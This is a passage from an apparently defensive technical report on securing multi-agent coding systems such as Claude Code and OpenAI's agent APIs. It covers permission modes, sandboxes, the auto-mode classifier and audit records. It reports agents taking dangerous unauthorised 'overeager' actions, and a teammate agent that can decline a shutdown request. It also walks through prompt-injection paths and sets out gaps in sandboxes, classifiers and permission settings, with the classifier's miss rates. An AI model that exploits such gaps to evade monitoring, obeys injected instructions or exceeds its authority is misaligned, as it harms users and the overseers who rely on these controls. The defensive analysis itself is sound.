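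There is less evidence on whether delegation makes a successful attack more damaging. Paul and Nandy argue that attacks on the orchestrator have the greatest impact because one compromised agent can then corrupt the whole workflow. This is plausible, but they measured how often agents exceeded their scope, not how much harm followed. A single agent with every tool and the full conversation would also be a valuable target. Delegation probably reduces the damage when a deceived subagent has few tools and little private information, and increases it when the subagent can direct other agents or write to files they all trust.

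## Limits on a subagent's tools, permissions and surroundings

Software outside the model can limit which tools and private information a subagent can access, regardless of what the model decides. An attacker who plants an instruction can still use anything the limits allow, so the exact scope of each limit matters.

### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, recommends such limits in its June 2026 brief, including some that no text in the model's context can override. It thinks that failures in the model and the harness are hard to predict, and that tool access and the environment where commands run are better suited to conventional controls, which apply the same rule every time. The Forum therefore advises against relying only on detecting injections.

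The main advice is least privilege. A test that some engineers call the "lethal trifecta" identifies a risky combination of access: private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An email agent with all three can read a stranger's message, collect private emails and send them to outsiders. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. For example, the agent could process mail only from trusted senders, or write only to approved recipients.

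Delegation makes this test harder to apply. In the safer version of the supplier example, no single agent's tools gave it all three abilities, but the team had all three, and the agents' reports connected them. A company therefore has to apply the test to the whole tree of agents. The Forum lists delegation hierarchies, along with memory and tool authorisation, among the design choices that can contain or amplify an agent's vulnerabilities.

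Developers, deployers and users share responsibility for these choices. The Forum expects developers to defend their models against injection. It expects deployers, the companies that offer an agent to users, to sandbox the agent, restrict its access and monitor it. Users decide which permissions to grant, and granting more increases the possible damage. Built-in orchestration moves some of this control to the vendor. A company that writes its own orchestrator can give every agent different tools, but one that uses a vendor's orchestrator can do so only if the vendor provides a setting.

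The Forum considers existing frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53 (a general catalogue of security controls), still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent.

The Forum acknowledges that tight limits can make agents less useful. It sees promise in adaptive least privilege, in which an agent receives a permission only when a task requires it and loses it immediately after. But much of an agent's value comes from recurring work, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, and an agent that lost its access after each run would need it again the next day.

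### Tool lists in Claude Code

As of November 2026, a Claude Code subagent's definition can include an allowlist of the only tools the subagent may use, a denylist of tools to remove, or both. If it has both, Claude Code applies the denylist first, so a tool on both lists is unavailable. A subagent with neither list keeps every tool it inherits.

An allowlist is usually safer than a denylist. If a colleague later connects the project to a new MCP server, an allowlist keeps the server's tools from the subagent, whereas a denylist does so only if it already excludes that server or all MCP tools.

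Tool names can also be misleading. One of Anthropic's examples removes a subagent's tools for writing and editing files but leaves it Bash, which runs shell commands. Shell commands can write files too, so this subagent is not read-only. Anthropic describes another subagent, which has Bash and three tools for reading and searching files, as unable to edit or write files. It has no dedicated tools for doing so, but whether it can change files through Bash depends on the permission rules, the permission mode and any sandbox.

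The denylist removes whole tools, so an entry meant to block only `git push`, the command that uploads code, removes the subagent's access to Bash entirely. To block a single command, a developer needs a deny rule in the settings, which applies to the main conversation and all its subagents.

A deny rule against reading a file covers Claude's file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading that file. Anthropic explains that the rule does not cover a program that opens the file directly. Only the operating system can reliably block every program from reading the file.

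A typing mistake can also weaken a limit. If a developer misspells the name of the denylist field, Claude Code ignores the field without reporting an error, and the subagent keeps the tools the field was meant to remove. Recent versions record the mistake in a debug log, but the developer has to know to check it. By contrast, if the developer misspells every tool in an allowlist, Claude Code usually refuses to start the subagent.

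### Limits on starting more agents

Users can block particular types of subagent, or remove the tool that starts them. If the main agent runs from a definition, the definition can also list the types of subagent the agent may start, such as a worker and a researcher.

When the same list appears in a subagent's definition, Claude Code ignores the types in it, so the subagent can start any type that the session permits until it reaches the depth limit. To control which types a subagent starts, a company has to block types for the whole session or take away the subagent's tool for starting others.

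The default caps of three layers and 20 running subagents mainly stop a model from building an ever deeper tree of agents or starting hundreds at once, which would be expensive and hard to follow. They do little against an injection that needs only one subagent.

A subagent's definition can limit how many turns it takes. When the subagent reaches the limit, Claude receives its partial output and can resume it, so the limit pauses the work but doesn't cap the total.

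### Servers, hooks and folder trust

The MCP server setting in a subagent's definition can keep tools away from the main agent. In one of Anthropic's examples, a subagent that tests web pages gets a server for controlling a browser. The main agent cannot call the browser tools directly, though it can still have the subagent use them.

This setting only adds a server, so the tester keeps the MCP tools it inherits unless a tool list removes them. In an agent team, a teammate running inside the main terminal ignores the setting and loads the servers in the project's and user's settings instead, as Anthropic documented in October 2026.

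A hook is a script that Claude Code runs at a set point, such as before a tool call. Unlike a tool list, it can permit some uses of a tool and block others. One example from Anthropic lets a subagent read a database but not change it. Before each shell command runs, the script searches it for words such as INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE. If the script finds one, Claude Code blocks the command and gives the subagent the reason. A hook in the session's settings checks every subagent's calls, while a hook in a subagent's definition runs only for that subagent.

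The script only checks for listed words, so it would block a harmless search for the word "delete" and could miss a change made by a program whose command contains none of them. A read-only database account would be more reliable. The hook can also fail without blocking anything, which happens on macOS and Linux if the developer forgets to make the script executable.

A project folder can contain subagent files, so anyone who downloads a project also gets its subagent definitions, which may have been written by strangers. According to Anthropic, when a user starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Until the user trusts that folder itself, and not just a parent folder, Claude Code does not connect MCP servers defined in the project's subagent files or run the hooks in those files.

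These checks stop a downloaded project from using its subagent files to start programs on the user's computer. The subagent still runs, but without its hooks, so a hook meant to protect a database, for example, would have no effect. Putting the hook in the user's own settings avoids this problem.

Claude Code records trust by folder path, and it picks up changes to a subagent file within seconds. So an update to a trusted project could apparently change what a subagent does without the user reviewing the new version. Subagents from plugins, which are installable add-ons, have tighter limits because Claude Code ignores any hooks, MCP servers or permission mode in their definitions.

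### How permission modes combine

A subagent may have a tool but still need approval to use it. The permission mode decides when. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six:

- `default` lets Claude read without asking, but prompts the user before most other actions.
- `acceptEdits` also allows file edits and common file commands without a prompt.
- `plan` is for exploring a project before changing it.
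- `auto` has a second model review actions in place of the user.
- `dontAsk` refuses any action that would need a prompt.
- `bypassPermissions` skips almost all prompts.

Deny rules apply in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`.

In Claude Code, a subagent inherits the main conversation's permission mode unless its definition specifies another. Even then, if the main conversation is in `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto`, Claude Code ignores the subagent's setting and uses the main conversation's mode. If the main conversation is in `plan`, an ordinary subagent stays in `plan`. If it is in `default` or `dontAsk`, the subagent's own setting applies, except that the subagent cannot enter `bypassPermissions`, or `auto` where `auto` is unavailable.

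The table shows the results for three pairs under the November 2026 rules.

| Main conversation's mode | Mode in the subagent's definition | Mode the subagent runs in | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions` | `plan` | `bypassPermissions` | A subagent meant only to plan can act with almost no prompts |
| `default` | `bypassPermissions` | `default` | The user still receives prompts |
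| `default` | `acceptEdits` | `acceptEdits` | The subagent can edit project files without a prompt, although the main agent cannot |

A developer who relies on `plan` mode to keep a subagent from changing anything may get no protection, because terminal sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans normally start in `auto`, which overrides the subagent's setting. An allowlist with no shell or writing tools is more dependable, because a permission mode does not give a subagent tools that its list excludes.

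The opposite problem arises when a main conversation in `default` mode starts a subagent in `acceptEdits` mode, which gives the subagent more freedom than the agent that started it. Cai and colleagues proposed that no parent should be able to give a child access that the parent itself lacks. Claude Code applies a similar principle only to `bypassPermissions`, and this restriction is fairly recent, requiring version 2.1.267 or later.

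Teammates start in the lead's permission mode. Nobody can choose a different mode for a teammate at launch, but the user can change it afterwards. If the lead bypasses permissions, so does the whole team. However, teammates do not inherit `dontAsk` mode, which refuses everything outside an approved list.

### Separate contexts, file copies and sandboxes

People use "isolation" for three arrangements that protect different things. The weakest is a separate context, which divides only the agents' conversations.

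A worktree is a feature of Git, the program many developers use to track changes to code, that gives an agent its own copy of a project's files. Its main purpose is to keep agents from overwriting each other's edits. Anthropic describes four checks that Claude Code applied to worktrees in late 2026. Claude Code stopped Claude's file tools from editing the main copy, and it blocked shell commands that ran in the main copy and commands that redirected Git there. It also refused a command if it could not tell from the text whether any Git operation would stay inside the worktree. For PowerShell commands, it checked only where they ran.

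None of these checks tracks which files an ordinary shell command writes. A command that copies a file into the main project without using Git can pass all four, leaving only the permission rules or a sandbox to stop it. Worktrees also share the project's Git directory. If a user permanently approves a shell command in one worktree, the approval usually applies to the main project and all its other worktrees, even after the first worktree is gone.

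A separate copy of a repository can also contain the same secrets as the original. Git normally leaves ignored files, such as those that hold passwords, out of a new worktree, but developers can list such files for Claude Code to copy so that programs will run there. Claude Code then copies them into every worktree it creates with Git, including those for subagents that do not need the passwords.

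A sandbox restricts what a running program can reach. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to limit the files and network addresses available to shell commands and any programs they start. In Anthropic's view, an effective sandbox needs both limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

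Claude Code's built-in sandbox was off by default in late 2026, and Anthropic documents several other gaps. The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude's file and web tools, hooks or local MCP servers, so its list of permitted websites does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The retry normally needs approval, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. Users can change the settings to prevent retries outside the sandbox and make Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable.

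A container or virtual machine can isolate the whole Claude Code process, including the tools that the built-in sandbox doesn't cover. Anthropic calls for this or a similar boundary when Claude runs in `bypassPermissions` mode. It also warns that even inside that boundary, an agent with network access can leak whatever it can read, and an agent that can write to the project can damage the code.

| Arrangement | What it separates | What it leaves open |
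|---|---|---|
| Separate context | Conversations | Shared files, tools, credentials and network access |
| Worktree | Working copies of a project | Network access, the shared Git directory and files written by ordinary shell commands |
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands from the rest of the computer | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers and any permitted destinations |
| Container or virtual machine around the whole process | All the agents together from the rest of the computer | Anything inside the boundary, and any permitted network access |

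A boundary around the whole process does not separate the agents inside it. If one subagent reads hostile web pages and another holds private files, both still run in the same container. A Claude Code subagent's definition has no sandbox setting, so a developer apparently cannot use the definition to give the web reader a stricter sandbox than other subagents. In Codex, a subagent's file can specify a sandbox mode.

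### OpenAI's controls

OpenAI's two APIs have fewer settings for individual subagents. Most of their controls apply to the whole tree of agents, which makes them simpler to check but less precise.

The firmest limit is to leave delegation off. In the Responses API, it is off unless a request turns it on. In the Agents API, a customer can omit the multi-agent setting or set it to false. OpenAI notes that changes to a saved agent affect only new sessions, so editing the agent won't stop delegation in a session that is already running. An instruction not to start subagents is weaker than either setting because it works only if the model follows it.

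Customers of either API can also lower the number of subagents that run at once. A limit of one makes subagents work one at a time but does not restrict how many the model starts in total.

OpenAI's multi-agent mode does not support `max_tool_calls`, the Responses API's usual cap on tool calls, so customers have to limit runs in other ways. A customer's program executes the function tools, so it can count those calls and refuse any beyond a set number. It cannot do this for calls to tools that run on OpenAI's servers, such as web search.

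The list of tools in a request is the main way to apply least privilege in the Responses API. Every agent gets the whole list, so the customer has to consider whether the most exposed agent should have each tool. If a subagent will read the web, the safest request includes no tool for sending email. The customer's program can send the email after the agents have finished.

The program could also apply finer rules than the API does. OpenAI labels output with the name of the agent that produced it, so a program could apparently run an email request from `/root` and refuse the same request from a subagent, even if the hostile web page had persuaded the subagent to make it. But the subagent could still ask the root to send the email. If the root agreed, the program would run the request because it came from `/root`.

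Agents API customers can also leave out the shared environment. One of OpenAI's examples does this and adds no tools. The main agent gives each of two subagents a set of release notes and combines their summaries. A malicious sentence in the notes could mislead a subagent, but the subagent would have no files to change and no way to contact outsiders. The attack could spread only through the summary the subagent returns to the main agent.

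## Automated checks on handoffs and messages

Tool lists and sandboxes can't block an unwanted action without also blocking wanted ones that need the same permission. A subagent that has to upload code to do its job could also upload it to the wrong place. A person might notice, but people who approve dozens of actions in a session tend to stop reading them closely. Some developers therefore have a second model review what agents do.

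Claude Code's auto mode, the most fully documented system of this kind, reviews handoffs between agents as well as individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview. By late 2026, according to Anthropic, it was the default starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode screens both what an agent reads and what it does. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans each tool result, such as a web page or command output, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to the user's request.

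Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules. It then allows most file reads and most edits inside the project, which users can review afterwards in version history. A separate classifier reviews most other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and requests to start a subagent.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is yes, the same model reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and confirms or lifts the block. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower and more expensive reasoning is rarely needed. *Auto Mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes a similar design.

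The classifier's rules are written in plain English, and Anthropic ranks them. Hard blocks apply regardless of what the user wants, and the built-in hard block covers sending private data to outsiders. Soft blocks cover destructive actions, such as overwriting a project's history. An exception in the rules can lift a soft block. The user can also lift one, but only by asking for that exact action.

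Users and companies can add their own rules. Claude Code ignores auto mode rules in a project's settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project could come with its own exceptions.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md files and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file reads. It does not receive the agent's prose or tool results, because either could mislead it.

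Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads a file telling it to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". If the agent tries to do so, the classifier can detect this without the file, because the tool call shows secrets going to an outside address and the user's messages contain no request for that.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions when it received everything, perhaps because the agent's own account of events influenced it. With only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

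An attacker therefore has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and make it choose an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that hasn't read the attacker's text. This is much harder than misleading the agent alone. One gap is that a downloaded project can include its own CLAUDE.md file, through which a stranger's words can apparently reach the classifier.

Anthropic lists these inputs only for review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's requests. The documentation doesn't specify what that review receives, so this description may not apply to those sessions.

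The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation for each check to find them, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. The limit may also be missing in a new subagent. A deny rule in the settings still applies in both cases.

### Following one delegated task

In the earlier software update example, an orchestrator has a subagent install an add-on that a stranger recommended on a web page. If the orchestrator is Claude in auto mode, the probe scans the page first. A blatant order to ignore the user would probably trigger a warning, but a polite recommendation might not look like an attack.

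Claude then writes the task and requests a subagent. Before the subagent starts, the classifier compares the task with the user's request. The default exceptions cover add-ons the project already lists, but apparently not new ones. If the classifier blocks the task, no subagent starts. Claude usually receives the name of the rule the task broke, and can look for another way to do the work.

A user can't skip this check with a rule that approves all new subagents, because Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode. Releases before 2.1.178 may not have the check. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, they reviewed a subagent's actions but not its task.

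The classifier may also let the task through, since Anthropic says this check blocks tasks that look dangerous, and installing an add-on is routine work for a programmer. The subagent's actions are then harder to judge because the task looks like the user's own request.

Each of the subagent's actions goes through the same process as an action in the main conversation. If the subagent tried to send the project's passwords to an unknown server, the classifier should block it, since no request can override the rule against this. It would be less likely to catch the add-on's installer sending them, because the classifier reviews the command that starts the installer, not everything the installer does.

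When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work as a whole, along with its final report, because actions that each passed review separately may look suspicious as a sequence.

If the classifier finds a problem at this point, it only adds a warning to the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note to verify the work before relying on it. Auto mode is stricter about single actions. When Anthropic's servers review an action but return no verdict, Claude Code blocks it.

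The return check can't undo anything the subagent has already done. Withholding the report would protect the orchestrator better, but it would discard useful work whenever the classifier was wrong. A warning is a compromise that works only if the orchestrator acts on it. The warning comes from the harness, rather than from an agent as in the Crew AI experiments, so it will reach the orchestrator.

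An agent can also keep trying after the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic first described Claude Code as ending such a run, but by late 2026 Claude Code let the agent continue without the blocked action. A misled agent could then keep trying variations of that action, and the classifier would have to catch every harmful one.

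### Messages between agents

Agents can also message each other in the middle of a task, and checks at the start and end would miss those messages. Since early August 2026, the classifier has reviewed every message from one Claude Code agent to another before delivery. A blocked message never reaches its recipient, so this check is stricter than the one on final reports. But the classifier allows messages between agents in the same session by default, so it presumably blocks only those that break some other rule.

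Claude Code also tells the recipient that the message came from another Claude session and not from the user. This matters most when an agent claims to have the user's approval, for example to delete some files. According to Anthropic, the classifier treats that claim as untrusted, and a message from a teammate can't answer a permission prompt. An approval passed on by a teammate therefore shouldn't authorize anything, even if the user really gave it. This should stop false approvals that came from a web page, but the user may have to repeat real ones.

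The label gives a subagent less protection from its own orchestrator. Anthropic explains that a subagent treats messages from the agent that started it as normal directions, even when they change the plan partway through. If a hostile page has misled the orchestrator, the subagent will tend to follow the orchestrator's new instructions. The remaining protection comes from the classifier, which reviews both the message and the subagent's later actions, and from the subagent's permission settings, which no message can change.

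A user's separate Claude Code sessions can also message each other. Anthropic protects the receiving session partly with code and partly with instructions to the model. Code ensures that a command in a message arrives as plain text and doesn't run, and that the user still gets the usual permission prompts. But Claude is only instructed not to change its configuration at another session's request, and not to ask another session to do something its own session has blocked. A misled model might break either rule.

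By default, Claude Code holds a message between two sessions for the user's approval if only one of them skips permission prompts. Otherwise, a less restricted session could send instructions to a more restricted one, or a more restricted session could get a less restricted one to act for it. If the user doesn't respond within five minutes, Claude Code normally discards the message. Users can also set a session to refuse all messages from other sessions.

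### Scanning subagents' reports

Claude Code adds its own notes to a conversation in a special format. If a subagent's report contains text in that format, copied from a web page, the orchestrator could mistake it for a real note from Claude Code. The orchestrator could also mistake text laid out like a new turn for a message from the user.

To prevent this, Claude Code scans each final report before the orchestrator reads it, as Anthropic documented in November 2026. The scan puts a backslash into anything that imitates the harness's output, so the orchestrator reads it as ordinary text. It also adds a warning line at the top if the report imitates one of the harness's tags or mentions certain permission settings, such as the one that turns off permission prompts. The scan never deletes or rewords anything.

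Anthropic says the scan doesn't judge whether text is malicious and doesn't replace restrictions on what a subagent can reach. The scan also doesn't change what an instruction in a report can do. If the orchestrator follows the instruction, the resulting tool call faces the same permission checks and sandbox as any other.

The scan looks for particular patterns, so it would probably miss a hostile instruction in ordinary English or a false statement, such as a made-up price from a supplier's website. But an honest report on how Claude Code's permission settings work could get the warning line.

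Reports returned as a subagent's result also carry a header identifying them as the subagent's output. The header marks any instructions or claims of approval in the report as the subagent's own words, with no authority from the user. This follows the rule in Claude's constitution, but the header identifies only the subagent, not the web pages or files each statement is based on.

### The first evaluation

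Anthropic first tested the classifier when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests used three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions
- 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised
- 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
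|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. The number of undetected attempts to send data out rose from 18 to 57.

The 17% figure is about nine of 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

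Because agents make many tool calls, even a 0.4% false alarm rate can affect many tasks. If a task involves 200 harmless calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real errors probably cluster, since a classifier that wrongly blocks a command once may do so again. A wrong block usually does little harm because Claude receives the refusal and tries another approach.

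These tests cover individual actions and don't isolate handoffs. Anthropic gives no error rates for the check on a delegated task, the check on a returning subagent or the review of messages. Performance could differ, because a task description is vaguer than a command. "Tidy up the old files" might lead to a harmless deletion or a disastrous one. The return check has more information, but it must find a problem in a long series of actions that the classifier has already approved.

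### The results behind the August 2026 default

Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports four newer sets of results, but none includes separate figures for handoffs.

The first was an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them and let 116 through. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

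Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so those who used auto mode may have been doing less risky work.

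Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, and withheld others for a second test. On the attacks Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those previously missed, but missed about 2% of those previously caught. Overall, the miss rate on the withheld attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the improvement was general, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to attacks it had never received.

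The last test measured prompt injection directly. Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tried 72 indirect injections ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even when the latest Claude models bypassed permissions instead of using auto mode, injections succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because so few attacks succeeded without auto mode, the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness.

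The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated review because the attacks succeeded more often to begin with. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, 19.03% of attempts succeeded (about 137). In a mode called Auto-review, 5.83% did (about 42). This suggests that automated review can stop many attacks that get past the model.

Comparisons between the two companies' products need more caution. Anthropic commissioned the test, which left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, which might favour either company. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic's account doesn't cover how Auto-review treats a delegated task or a subagent's report.

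## Human approval and records of agents' actions

Automated review still leaves some decisions to people. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person answers most permission requests, and even auto mode prompts the user after repeated blocks. When several agents work at once, that person has to judge requests from agents whose work they haven't followed. If something goes wrong, they may also need to find out which agent was responsible and on whose authority it acted.

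### Permission requests from several agents

As of November 2026, a Claude Code subagent running in the foreground blocks the main conversation, and the user answers its permission requests as they arise. When a background subagent needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name, according to Anthropic. The user can approve it, or press Esc to refuse that one action without stopping the subagent.

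The name shows which agent made the request but not why. With a single agent, the user has often just watched the steps that led to it. A background subagent may have read twenty web pages that the user never opened. The user can read its transcript before answering, but that takes much longer than pressing a key.

According to OpenAI, a Codex user can receive an approval request from another agent's thread while looking at the main one. Codex labels the request with its source, and an earlier version of OpenAI's guide describes a key the user can press to open that thread before answering.

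In Claude Code, if the user grants a subagent permission for the rest of the session, the grant covers the whole session, including the main conversation. Suppose a subagent that tests a website asks to run a command that uploads files, and the user allows it for the session, meaning to trust only that agent with that job. A second subagent, which has been reading strangers' web pages, can then run the same command without a prompt if it has the shell tool. Approving each upload separately would avoid this, but the user would have to answer more prompts.

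Permission requests from teammates in an agent team also appear in the lead's session. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2026 that this can create friction, and suggested approving common operations in the settings before starting a team. This is sensible for a narrow operation such as running a code formatter, but Anthropic found that many users allow any shell command. Manual mode keeps such broad rules in force. Auto mode drops them when it starts, because otherwise its classifier would never review the commands that can do the most damage.

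### Plans that nobody reviews

For complex or risky work, a user can have a teammate plan before it changes anything. The user puts the lead in plan mode and asks for the teammate, which then explores the project without editing it. When its plan is ready, the teammate sends the lead a request for approval.

As of October 2026, Claude Code approved a teammate's request for plan approval as soon as it arrived. The lead didn't review the plan, and the user got no separate prompt. The teammate then left plan mode and started work. Its edits and commands still went through the usual permission checks, so the automatic approval didn't authorise any particular action.

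When a plan is approved without the user reviewing it, the user loses a good opportunity to catch a mistake. A user who only wanted a new button could easily question a plan to replace the project's whole login system. Later prompts show the same work one edit at a time, and each edit may look reasonable. Someone reading the messages afterwards could also take the approval as evidence that a person had agreed to the plan.

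### What a 93% approval rate implies

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue," in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user might accept 93% of requests. Stronger evidence of carelessness comes from Anthropic's later experiment, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, about twice the 7% of everyday prompts that users refuse. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people barely distinguish a dangerous request from a routine one.

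Neither figure separates subagents' requests from the main agent's. Delegation probably makes the problem worse, since the number of requests can grow with the number of agents while the user's attention stays the same. If one agent makes ten requests an hour, five agents in parallel might make 50. At the average rate, the user would refuse three or four of them. Spending 30 seconds on each request to find the right ones to refuse would take 25 minutes of every hour, and opening the subagents' transcripts would take longer.

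Auto mode has reduced the number of prompts since Anthropic published the 93% figure. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully if they are rarer and more serious, but Anthropic's figures don't measure this.

### Watching and stopping agents

Claude Code lists running subagents in a panel below the prompt, arranged as a tree if some have started others. The user can open any agent's transcript and send it a message. When a background subagent finishes successfully, its row disappears at once, but the user can still open the subagent from a task list for 30 seconds.

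Once every agent in the panel has been idle for 30 seconds, their rows disappear. The teammates are still running and can receive messages, so an empty panel doesn't mean that the team has shut down.

The user can stop a selected subagent by pressing `x`. If Claude then sends that subagent a message, Claude Code doesn't deliver it and notifies Claude that the agent was cancelled. A misled orchestrator therefore can't use a message to restart an agent that the user has just stopped. Claude can also stop subagents itself, but a later message from Claude restarts those.

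The user can instead ask the lead to shut a teammate down, but the teammate can decline and explain why. A teammate that agrees may first finish its current tool call. Shutting down an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done.

OpenAI's Responses API lets the model, not the customer, interrupt an individual agent. As OpenAI documented in November 2026, other agents can interrupt a subagent's turn, and OpenAI's servers carry out the interruption. With ordinary web requests, the customer's program can still end the whole run by not sending the next request when the agents pause for one of the customer's own tools.

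### OpenAI's records of who acted

The Responses API labels each item of output with an agent's name. If `/root/reviewer` calls a customer's tool to change a file, the record shows the reviewer's name, the tool and the details of the call. A separate item records the creation of each subagent, and a shared identifier links that item to its result.

On a message between agents, the label names the recipient, and a separate field names the author. A logging program that treats the label as the author of every item would therefore attribute a subagent's report to the root.

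As of October 2026, each command in the Agents API belonged to a turn, and the customer's program had to look up that turn to find the subagent that ran the command. If the subagent field was empty, the main agent had run it.

OpenAI warns that the live stream of events from the Agents API is not a full transcript. It includes the text of messages between agents when available, but records of coordination, such as the creation of a subagent, can omit the message. Customers have to use the saved items and turns to inspect earlier work, including each subagent's history. A company that stores only the live stream may find gaps when it investigates an incident.

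### Encrypted messages between agents

The Responses API encrypts the messages that agents send each other. A customer can see that the root agent started a subagent, what it named the task and how much of its context it passed on, but not the instructions it wrote. Multi-agent mode also doesn't provide reasoning summaries, which are short accounts of a model's thinking that might explain why it delegated.

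The customer can apparently still read much of what a subagent produces. OpenAI's programming examples log each subagent's text, and its tool calls are readable too. The main gap in the record is therefore the task given to the subagent, where a stranger's suggestion can come to look like the user's request. If a subagent deletes the wrong folder, the customer can identify the subagent but can't check whether it misread a good instruction or followed a bad one. The customer also can't scan the task for hostile instructions the way the boundary checks in Paul and Nandy's experiments did.

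Codex users had seen the same change months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported that since early June 2026 the session history had shown an unreadable string in place of each delegated task. At the time of the report, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used encrypted messages, while GPT-5.6 Luna still used readable ones. Several developers also said that some handoffs failed because the subagent's side couldn't decrypt the task.

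In *Regression* (ignatremizov, 2026), a GitHub bug report, a developer objected that the change removed the readable audit trail. The developer also built a modified version of Codex with three settings, which *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) lists as encrypted messages, encrypted messages with a readable copy for the user, and fully readable messages.

OpenAI had not explained the encryption when The Decoder reported on it, and OpenAI's November 2026 guide to the Responses API gives no reason either. The blogger Vaughan relays a reported reply from OpenAI that the protocol "remains under development". The Decoder discusses two speculative motives. OpenAI may want to stop rivals from training their models on the messages, or it may be protecting privacy, since its API already encrypts some intermediate data so that customers can send it back later without OpenAI storing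 a readable copy.

Vaughan argues that giving the user a readable copy would not affect the secure delivery of messages between models. This is right if OpenAI only wants to protect the messages on their way to the subagent. But if it wants to keep them from rivals, some of whom may be customers, a readable copy would let those customers read them.

Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript in a separate file on the user's computer. The files survive when Claude Code shortens the main conversation, but by default it deletes them after 30 days. They are in the user's folders, so an agent with unrestricted shell access could presumably alter them. A company that needs reliable evidence should copy them to a place its agents can't reach.

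### An audit record for one file change

Suppose Maya, a developer, asks an orchestrator to update a website's login page. The orchestrator gives the job to a subagent, which edits `login.html` after Maya approves that one edit. A useful audit record would have five fields, and the table shows how fully OpenAI's and Anthropic's multi-agent guides document each one.

| Field | Example entry | Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | OpenAI Responses API, November 2026 | OpenAI Agents API, October 2026 |
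|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who requested it | Maya | Partly: her message is in the session, but no field for her identity | No field for a person; the customer's program must record it | No field for a person |
| Who delegated it | Main agent | Yes: the delegation appears as a tool call | Yes, but with the task encrypted | Yes: the creation record identifies the agent |
| Which agent acted | Login-page subagent | Yes: each subagent has its own transcript | Yes: the agent's name is on the tool call | Yes, for commands, through the turn |
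| Which tool it used | File editor | Yes: in the transcript | Yes: in the tool call | Yes, for commands |
| Whose permission it had | Maya, for this edit only | The prompt names the subagent, but the guide describes no stored record | No field; the customer's program can record its own decision | No field described |

The last field is the least complete, and standing permissions make it harder to fill in. If Maya had allowed all edits two hours earlier, when a different subagent asked, "approved by Maya" would be true but misleading. The record should include when she gave permission, which agent asked for it and how long it lasted.

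Even a complete record of this kind lists only people and agents. If a web page had led the orchestrator to change the login page, the record would still list Maya as the person who requested the work.

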